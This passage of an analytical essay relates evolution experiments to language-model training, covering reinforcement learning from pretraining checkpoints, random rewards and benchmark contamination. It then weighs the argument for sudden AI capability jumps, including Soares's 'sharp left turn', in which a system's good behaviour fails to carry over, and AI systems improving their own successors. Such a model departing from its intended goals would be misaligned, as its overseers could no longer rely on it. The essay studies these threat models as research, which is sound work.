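Lenski's group froze samples of a single lineage at different times, then replayed evolution from them. The equivalent for language models is to start the same reinforcement learning from different checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during pretraining.

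Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during the pretraining of a model with 1 billion weights. Starting from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, the runs that worked raised the model's score on school arithmetic problems from about 2 to about 18 per cent. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens produced no improvement at all. Success was less certain from early checkpoints, as it was from early starting points in the citrate replays.

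A model with a low score can still have considerable ability. If it solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, it has about a 48 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts generally scored higher after reinforcement learning, so that likelihood is a useful measure of preparation.

The model's pretraining data mattered more than its size. On harder competition problems, a model four times as large started from a higher score but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to the original model's pretraining increased the gain substantially.

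Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, ran a similar test on OLMo-2 with newly generated arithmetic problems. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5 per cent at the start. After the same training, the best run from one reached 8.5 per cent and the best from the other 55 per cent. The starting scores therefore did not show which checkpoint would improve more.

After pretraining on 34 billion tokens, OLMo-2 gained an average of only 0.4 percentage points from reinforcement learning. After 3,896 billion, it gained 79.5 points, starting from 2.5 per cent. Bansal and colleagues' much smaller model had improved with reinforcement learning after far less pretraining, but mathematics made up about a fifth of its pretraining data, while general web text dominated OLMo-2's. Although the tests also differed, the contrast again suggests that the content of the pretraining data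 matters more than the amount.

Another experiment by Mao and colleagues separates the supply of useful attempts from the ability to learn from them. They took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen data. Each checkpoint generated a set of responses, which the researchers rewarded at random. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times each.

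| Responses from | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same responses and rewards. Leon and colleagues used the same logic when they tested an identical change, an active *citT*, in different strains. The large gap between the average and best scores shows how much still depended on luck.

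Preparation that doesn't show on one test may still show on another measure. In experiments with chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss predicted the level a model reached after reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning brought little gain when it started from weakly pretrained checkpoints. But more preparation doesn't always produce a larger jump. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the biggest boost when pretraining had included some difficult problems but not many, and a smaller one when pretraining had covered them thoroughly and left less to gain.

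### When random rewards improve a model

If the base model already has much of a new ability, even an uninformative reward might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to a safeguard called clipping, which limits how much one update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024, while one at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. Random updates could therefore strengthen habits that the model already has. One of Qwen's habits was to reason by writing code, which tended to help it.

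Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed memorization as an alternative explanation. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model could complete any problem from a newer set. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 during pretraining. When they trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model.

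The original starting score was also misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues showed that Qwen did much better before any reinforcement learning if they left out its standard chat format, so much of the apparent gain came from overcoming an unsuitable format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the random-reward result by the same group, reports a 19.4 per cent improvement on MATH-500 from changing only the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue more generally that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with improving reasoning.

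Memorization doesn't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that researchers had found the contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of task. Mao and colleagues used new arithmetic problems, yet random rewards raised one OLMo-2 checkpoint's score by an average of 26.8 points, and four of eight runs reached 59 per cent or more. But across twelve checkpoints from the same stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

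Mao and colleagues then replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When the prompt still asked the model to solve a maths problem and show its reasoning, some runs with random rewards improved. The best rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without that instruction, no run got above 23 per cent. The model could not have learned arithmetic from questions that contained none, so it must have become better at using what it already knew.

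According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, the cause is still open because the competing studies used different models, prompts and clipping. The cause matters for the comparison with evolution because a general habit of careful reasoning could prepare a model for many later abilities, while a memorized answer prepares it for only one question.

### Useful variants near pretrained weights

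Random changes to weights also show that a network's readiness to improve depends on its pretraining. Gan and Isola's method, which takes a vote among randomly altered copies of a network, failed on networks with no pretraining and on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights. It gave small gains at 0.5 billion weights, and accuracy rose rapidly from around 1.5 billion.

A much smaller experiment trained simple networks to continue curves and then altered their weights at random. Variants of an untrained network hardly differed. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so changing it couldn't help. A network trained on waves, lines and other shapes had variants that continued a curve in many different ways, some much better than the original. Training on varied shapes had made small changes in the weights produce varied behaviour, much as epistasis put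 new functions close to the working variants of the hormone receptor.

Most of the language-model variants were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to do worse on others. Some gains were also superficial. On one set of arithmetic problems, 19.0 percentage points of improvement came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

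Dufour and colleagues had reproduced the gains with every weight frozen. They then removed the random variants, sampling ordinary answers from an unchanged 7-billion-weight model and taking a majority vote. On Countdown this scored 92.1 per cent, compared with 91.7 for voting among altered copies and 66.6 for a single answer. Weaker models still benefited from selecting the best variants first. A higher score alone therefore doesn't show that useful specialists exist near the pretrained weights, though these results don't rule them out.

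When Gan and Isola also applied voting over 50 answers to other training methods, evolution strategies and two forms of reinforcement learning all reached about 79 per cent on Countdown. If very different searches from the same starting point reach similar scores, much of the preparation is probably already present in that starting point.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested how little has to change in a model to improve its performance. They froze each model's existing weights and trained only one list of numbers per layer, which the model added to its internal state in the same way for every input. Average accuracy across 18 models and 17 tasks rose from 62.0 to 74.6 per cent. LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights, reached 74.5 per cent, but in one of the models it required about 200 times as many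 adjustable numbers.

The added numbers don't depend on the input, so only the frozen model can distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already had the capacity for these tasks and that the added numbers only brought it out. They suggest that random changes to the weights sometimes have the same effect by chance.

A constant shift can also store something new. When models learned an arbitrary letter cipher or lookup table, which pretraining could not have contained, the shift again did as well as LoRA. Its success therefore indicates an existing capacity only if it extends to inputs the model did not see during adaptation. In the 17 tasks, the model also chooses from fixed answers or assigns labels, so part of the improvement may again come from learning how to respond.

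### Selecting networks for their ability to learn

Pretraining prepares a network for later tasks as a side effect. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) selected networks for this preparation directly. In each generation, they trained every network briefly and then scored it. The highest-scoring networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before the training, with small random mutations, so nothing a parent learned was passed on.

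One task was to learn which attributes belong to which items, such as plants, birds and fish. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the networks were no better at it before training than at the start, and their loss had stayed flat or risen. But they learned nearly eleven times as fast as networks that had not evolved, reaching the required standard in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

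In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, evolved networks kept the pole up for an average of 5 out of 1,000 time steps, while untrained ones averaged 7. These scores showed no benefit from evolution, but when the researchers compared individual movements, the evolved networks agreed with fully trained ones more often than chance would predict.

Selection acted on performance after learning, so the preparation was not neutral, though it looks neutral to anyone who measures only untrained performance. This is the Baldwin effect, in which selection can favour genotypes that make learning easier if learning improves survival. Gan and Isola compare pretrained models to products of this effect, but ordinary pretraining doesn't score a model on how well it adapts later, so any such readiness must have another cause.

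Midler and Pan Vazquez used small networks and tested each one on the task they had selected it for. The speedup also leaves out the thousands of generations that came first, each with its own training. As with the ribozymes that had stored variation, the last stage became faster, but the experiment doesn't show that the whole process did.

### Whether networks can produce new variation

Living things can keep generating variation within their bodies. The immune system makes many variants of the cells that recognize germs and multiplies those that work, and a developing brain grows surplus connections and prunes them. Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that neural networks can't produce variants locally like this, because training uses up their random starting variation and learning a new task then changes weights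 throughout the network.

Erden and Faltings also see a problem in how tightly a network's parts depend on each other. Suppose two networks each learn to detect an object and then move towards it. Joining one network's detector to the other's movement system will probably fail, because each network's parts have adjusted to its own internal signals. Genes can often switch on an existing process in a new place with a simple signal, which makes old parts easier to reuse. A population can also carry several equally good solutions until conditions favour one, whereas a single network has only one setting of its weights.

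The objection is right about ordinary gradient descent, but it overstates the limits on how networks can change. Dufour and colleagues altered one block of layers in a language model and recovered much of the gain from altering all of them, so useful variation can be confined to part of a network. Gröger and colleagues' shifts left the original weights intact. New training doesn't always destroy old knowledge, either. When Bansal and colleagues trained models on worked solutions, the models' scores on six general tests fell by an average of 4 to 8 points, but direct reinforcement learning left those scores essentially unchanged.

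In most of these cases, though, engineers decided which weights to freeze and which variants to keep, so the process that Erden and Faltings want was outside the network. Reinforcement learning comes closer to providing this process. The model makes many different attempts at the same problem, so a single set of weights produces new variation in behaviour, and training reinforces the attempts that work. That variation is limited to attempts that the current weights make reasonably likely, which is why Llama needed examples of backtracking before the same training could take it as far as Qwen.

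## The argument from human evolution to sudden AI gains

In debates about AI, the usual example of a sudden gain in ability is the human species. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, and their brains have the same main parts, but only humans have reached the moon. Some AI researchers expect AI systems to pull ahead just as suddenly. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

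1. Human abilities rose abruptly compared with the biological change behind them.
2. The cause was a general ability that crossed a threshold.
3. AI training resembles evolution in the respects that matter.
4. So AI ability will jump.

### Two versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have each made a version of this argument, though neither sets it out in exactly these steps.

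*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) uses human evolution mainly as evidence about how hard it is to find improvements to minds. Natural selection kept improving our ancestors' minds at a steady or somewhat rising rate, so further improvements can't have become drastically harder to find. Yudkowsky's argument for sudden gains adds a separate claim, that an AI able to redesign itself would use each gain to find the next one faster. He expects such a system either to stall without outside help or to improve very rapidly.

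In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system's skills start to work in fields far outside its training. Humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and Soares expects an AI to master fields such as physics and bioengineering in a similar way. Soares also predicts that the system's good behaviour will not carry over, much as people invented contraception although natural selection had favoured reproduction. This prediction about goals could be wrong even if the one about ability is right.

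Soares does not mean that the AI will improve itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Evidence about self-improvement therefore matters much more to Yudkowsky's version than to Soares's.

### How abrupt the human rise was

Human brains grew gradually. Yudkowsky puts the increase at about fourfold in five million years, which averages 0.0007 per cent per generation if a generation is 25 years. According to the magazine Sapiens, Eugène Dubois, who discovered the Java man fossil, calculated that its brain, relative to its body, fell between those of chimpanzees and modern humans. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the growth was gradual but argue that many slight improvements were enough to open a huge gap in ability.

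We can't tell from genetic comparisons how much human biology changed. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ by about 1.2 per cent where the two sequences line up, which is about 35 million letters. Roughly half of those changes happened in our own lineage. If one in a thousand of them had a useful effect, that would be about 17,000 useful changes. A single mutation can also matter far more than thousands of others, as it did in the citrate-eating bacteria.

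The archaeological record shows that modern technology came long after modern humans. Stone tools are about 2.5 million years old, *Homo sapiens* about 300,000, farming about 12,000 and writing about 6,000. Our species therefore spent 96 per cent of its history without farming. Soares argues for a sharp break on the grounds that humans far exceed other animals in airspeed, altitude and the weight they can carry. But nobody flew until 1783, and no known change in the brain came shortly before that.

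Readers debated this record in the comments on Kulveit's *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). One argued that our species must have had a special capacity from the start, because Neanderthal stone tools hardly changed in 500,000 years while human technology kept accelerating. Another replied that early *Homo sapiens* had no impressive technological lead over its relatives, and that farming, which began independently in six places, is a better candidate for a sharp break. The second reader has the stronger case, because people had spread across most of the world before farming began, so a new mutation is unlikely to explain its appearance in all six places.

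*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding 2020) concludes that the leap was recent, gradual and owed as much to culture as to biology. The first premise is true if we measure what human societies can do on an evolutionary timescale. It is much less clear that individual brains ever became abruptly more capable.

### A threshold in brains or in passing on knowledge

A threshold could lie in the individual brain, if beyond some point a person can grasp ideas that no chimpanzee could. It could also lie in the group, if beyond some point each generation gains more knowledge than it loses. These possibilities have different implications for AI, because language models already learn from text that records much of the knowledge people have accumulated.

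Arithmetic shows how a threshold in the group's transmission of knowledge could work. If each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on 90 per cent of everything it knows, the total levels off at 10 units. At 95 per cent it levels off at 20 units, and at 99 per cent at 100. Each additional percentage point raises the total by more than the last, but there is no threshold below perfect transmission.

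A threshold appears if knowledge also helps people discover more. Suppose each generation loses 5 per cent of the knowledge it inherits and discovers one new unit. Suppose its knowledge also leads to further discoveries worth either 4 or 6 per cent of what it inherited.

| Generations | Knowledge if discoveries add 4% | Knowledge if discoveries add 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 63 | 170 |
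| 1,000 | 100 | 2.1 million |

A small difference determines whether knowledge stalls or grows without limit, although the two societies look almost the same for the first ten generations. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such effects to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one new neutron on average, and grows exponentially if it releases slightly more than one. Crossing this kind of threshold does not require coordinated changes. Larger populations and better memory, teaching and language could each raise the rate a little, and each could be useful by itself.

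Yudkowsky argues that human brains differ from ape brains in how they work more than in their size. Selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough to produce a human, it should have taken much less than five million years. Size alone is certainly a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person. But a large brain needs a lot of energy and makes childbirth harder, which could also have slowed the evolution of larger brains.

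Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 per cent. If additional thinking brought little benefit, selection should favour the smaller brain, which uses less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so the extra brain tissue must have led to enough more surviving offspring to make up for the energy it used.

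The energy argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why bigger brains were an advantage. They may have helped people reason better or remember more of what others knew. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) reports the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that genetic and cultural change have been entwined for more than a million years. In this view, the long human childhood evolved because it gave people time to learn accumulated knowledge. Brain growth would then be partly an effect of culture, so it is hard to use as evidence that brains crossed a threshold first.

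Tests on young children and apes suggest that the largest early difference is in learning from others. A summary of Herrmann and colleagues' 2007 study gives these scores for children aged two and a half and for chimpanzees:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% |
| Adding quantities | 64% | 69% |
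| Using a tool | 23% | 74% |

Orangutans scored only 7 per cent on learning from a demonstration. These results favour the explanation that humans are better at passing on knowledge over the explanation that they are better at reasoning in general, but a toddler's brain is far from mature, and the apes had to learn from members of another species. Scientific American's *Sharing the Wealth (of Knowledge)* describes a similar comparison, in which Kevin Laland and colleagues gave a puzzle to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three to four. The researchers took the results as evidence that only humans can build on one another's discoveries over time.

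Simpler forms of these abilities are widespread. The World Economic Forum's *This is the impact that culture has had on our evolution* (2017) reports that primates with larger brains invent new behaviours, copy others and use tools more than those with smaller brains. It argues that advanced technology also requires culture that accumulates.

Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that culture produced most of humanity's gains in capability, and replies that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between their brains would probably never understand linear algebra. That is plausible, so the right kind of brain may be one of the requirements for advanced culture, but this doesn't show that it was the last one to be met. The evidence fits a threshold in the accumulation of culture at least as well as one in individual brains, and it comes from a single species that we study because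 it succeeded.

### What natural selection was favouring

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) disputes the comparison between evolution and AI development. Natural selection was not favouring chimpanzees that were better at science or at accumulating culture, because those skills did little to help an individual chimpanzee reproduce. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills may therefore have been available for a long time without spreading. When conditions changed and the skills began to aid reproduction, they could improve very quickly.

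Lenski's bacteria show the same pattern, since they kept improving on glucose, which selection strongly favoured, long before any of them could eat citrate.

Christiano expects AI to be different because developers are always trying to make it more useful. They should pick up simple improvements as these become available, and someone should build a slightly worse version of any powerful system before anyone builds the full version. Progress would still be fast by ordinary standards. In Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years, growing about 19 per cent a year, before it first doubles in one.

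Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, points out that this argument requires both that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture and that AI developers will not overlook comparably simple and powerful changes. Ngo gave these rough probabilities of 50 and 30 per cent. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 15 per cent.

Ngo considers three possible reasons why chimpanzees never developed advanced culture: it wasn't useful to them, selection didn't favour it directly, or it was too complex to evolve without other mental skills. Only the second clearly supports Christiano's argument. A speaker needs a listener, so the first individual with a talent for language might gain nothing from it. But Ngo notes that other cooperative behaviours overcame similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives.

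Ngo's examples about developers include the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also asks whether ideas and computing power can substitute for each other or make each other more valuable. If they make each other more valuable, a good idea causes a bigger jump the later someone finds it.

The transformer is evidence that this can happen, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with training budgets. Gundlach and colleagues roughly estimate that the immediate gain would have been more than four times as large if engineers had discovered the transformer in 2023 instead of 2017. This supports Ngo's point that constant effort to make AI more useful does not guarantee smooth progress.

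Developers can also directly optimize only for what they can measure, which doesn't include everything they want. Ngo calls this mismatch "capabilities misspecification", and thinks it could lead developers to miss abilities for some of the same reasons that natural selection did. Progress has recently accelerated on mathematics and programming tests, but not detectably on WeirdML's unusual problems, which fits this concern. The difference Christiano identified between AI development and evolution is real, but it is a difference of degree.

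### Learning that dies with the animal

Quintin Pope made a different objection in his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Animals learn throughout their lives, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Species therefore improved mainly through changes to their genes, which are slow. Human culture removed this limit by passing some of what people learn to the next generation.

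Pope estimates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reached the next generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The estimate assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second, or about 1.2 billion in 20 years, and that each adjustment equals one generation of genetic change. Nobody has measured that equivalence, so the figure only illustrates how large the bottleneck might have been.

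According to Pope, AI development has no comparable bottleneck. Developers put most of their computation into training one large model on knowledge that people have already accumulated. They don't train billions of models briefly, discard what the models learned and slightly adjust the starting point for the next batch. AI development therefore doesn't waste an enormous amount of learning that a small change could preserve, and the human jump gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI.

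Kulveit replies that Pope's account of animals is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Many animals pass on information outside their genes, for instance by teaching their young or, in the case of beavers, by leaving them dams. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same, which might let young animals copy their parents. If animals already had these ways of passing on information, it is puzzling that they didn't use them more, given how much they stood to gain.

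The objection corrects Pope's claim that animals lose everything, but it doesn't refute the idea of a threshold. In the arithmetic above, a society that passes on 90 per cent of its knowledge still stalls. Knowledge accumulates only if each generation passes on more than it received, and chimpanzees' low score for learning from a demonstration suggests that they can pass on only a limited amount.

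More importantly, Kulveit argues that nobody knows which change came first. Fire saved energy on digestion, language made cooperation easier, and ideas began to compete and evolve. About ten thousand generations of genetic change have since adapted people to culture, so the traits that make us unusual today may not be the ones that started the process. Similarly, chihuahuas are far friendlier than wolves, but that doesn't mean their wolf ancestors had a hidden store of friendliness.

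To show why the cause matters, Kulveit imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string greatly raises fitness. Brains could have had ample capacity to pass on knowledge long before anyone discovered the string. A jump of that kind would depend on a rare discovery, as some evolutionary innovations depend on a rare mutation. Something similar might happen in AI.

If the cause of the human jump is unknown, Pope can't rule out every relevant resemblance between evolution and AI. Soares's argument is also weaker, because we have no good reason to expect an unidentified mechanism to operate in AI. Kulveit also doubts that human evolution supports strong conclusions about sudden change. In their 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the cause is unknown, but conclude that nobody can tell how close AI is to a similar threshold. That is a reason for caution, but it is a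 weaker claim than a prediction that AI will cross such a threshold.

Their own figures are evidence against one simple version of the threshold. The human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Language models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, based on an unofficial estimate of GPT-4's size, which amounts to about five fourfold increases. If one such increase were normally enough to produce a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans, we should have seen several such gaps. Size could still matter in combination with something these models lacked.

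### Learning after deployment

AI systems may have lacked a lasting memory of what they learn in use. Kulveit gives the example of explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat in which the model no longer knows it. A model can therefore learn something in millions of conversations without being changed by them. This is close to Pope's description of animals, except that the learning disappears when the conversation ends. Yudkowsky and Soares list long-term memory and continuous learning among the missing pieces that might make AI systems suddenly much more capable.

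*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) explains why simply continuing to train the weights is difficult. Training a network on a new task can destroy what it knew about an old one. Training on both tasks together avoids the problem, which shows that the network has room for both, but storing and repeating all the old examples becomes impractical as they build up. Erden also claims that current methods are completely unable to add knowledge without erasing what came before. That is too strong, since Bansal and colleagues' models kept their general skills through reinforcement learning.

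AI systems that kept and shared what they learned would recreate part of the condition that Pope says is missing. Suppose 100,000 copies of a model each work out one useful thing a day. The model gains nothing if each copy forgets its discovery, but if even 1 per cent of the discoveries reach every copy, each copy gains up to 1,000 a day. The real gain would be smaller, because many copies would discover the same things and some would pass on mistakes. The systems would also need a reliable way to reject errors, which is easier in mathematics and programming than in most other fields.

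This possibility supports the third premise, that AI resembles evolution in the relevant respect. But Pope thinks humans started with almost no such channel, while AI already has some. Engineers can train one model on examples written by another, and later models learn from useful discoveries that people record in text. The size of any jump would depend on how much useful learning is still being lost, which nobody has estimated well.

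Yudkowsky considers whether such a gain could happen only once. Humans may have crossed the threshold for sharing knowledge already, and going from no sharing to 1 per cent might matter more than going from 1 to 99 per cent. But the printing press seems to have brought great gains long after speech and writing, so better transmission still helped. AI systems that could copy complete skills to one another would improve transmission much further than people can.

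### AI systems that do AI research

AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, including much of the programming. Pope accepts that this could produce very fast progress, but through a different process from the one behind human progress. People built up knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, whereas AI systems doing research could improve the design of their successors. If this loop is strong enough, AI ability could jump even if all three premises about human evolution are false. Evidence about this loop therefore bears directly on the conclusion, and on the self-improvement step in Yudkowsky's version.

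The loop has a threshold like the one in the calculation for culture. If each improvement leads to further improvements half as large, the total gain is twice the first one. If they are 90 per cent as large, it is ten times the first, and at 100 per cent or more it keeps growing until something else runs out.

Experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a research project spends half its time on thinking and programming, and the other half on waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Yudkowsky expects researchers to respond to such bottlenecks by investing in whatever is slowest, but acknowledges that building new equipment takes much longer than writing a better algorithm.

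The measured acceleration in AI doesn't yet show how strong the loop is, because it seems to have begun before AI systems did much AI research, and other changes contributed to it. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would need to compare similar projects with the same computing budget, varying only how much of the research AI systems did.
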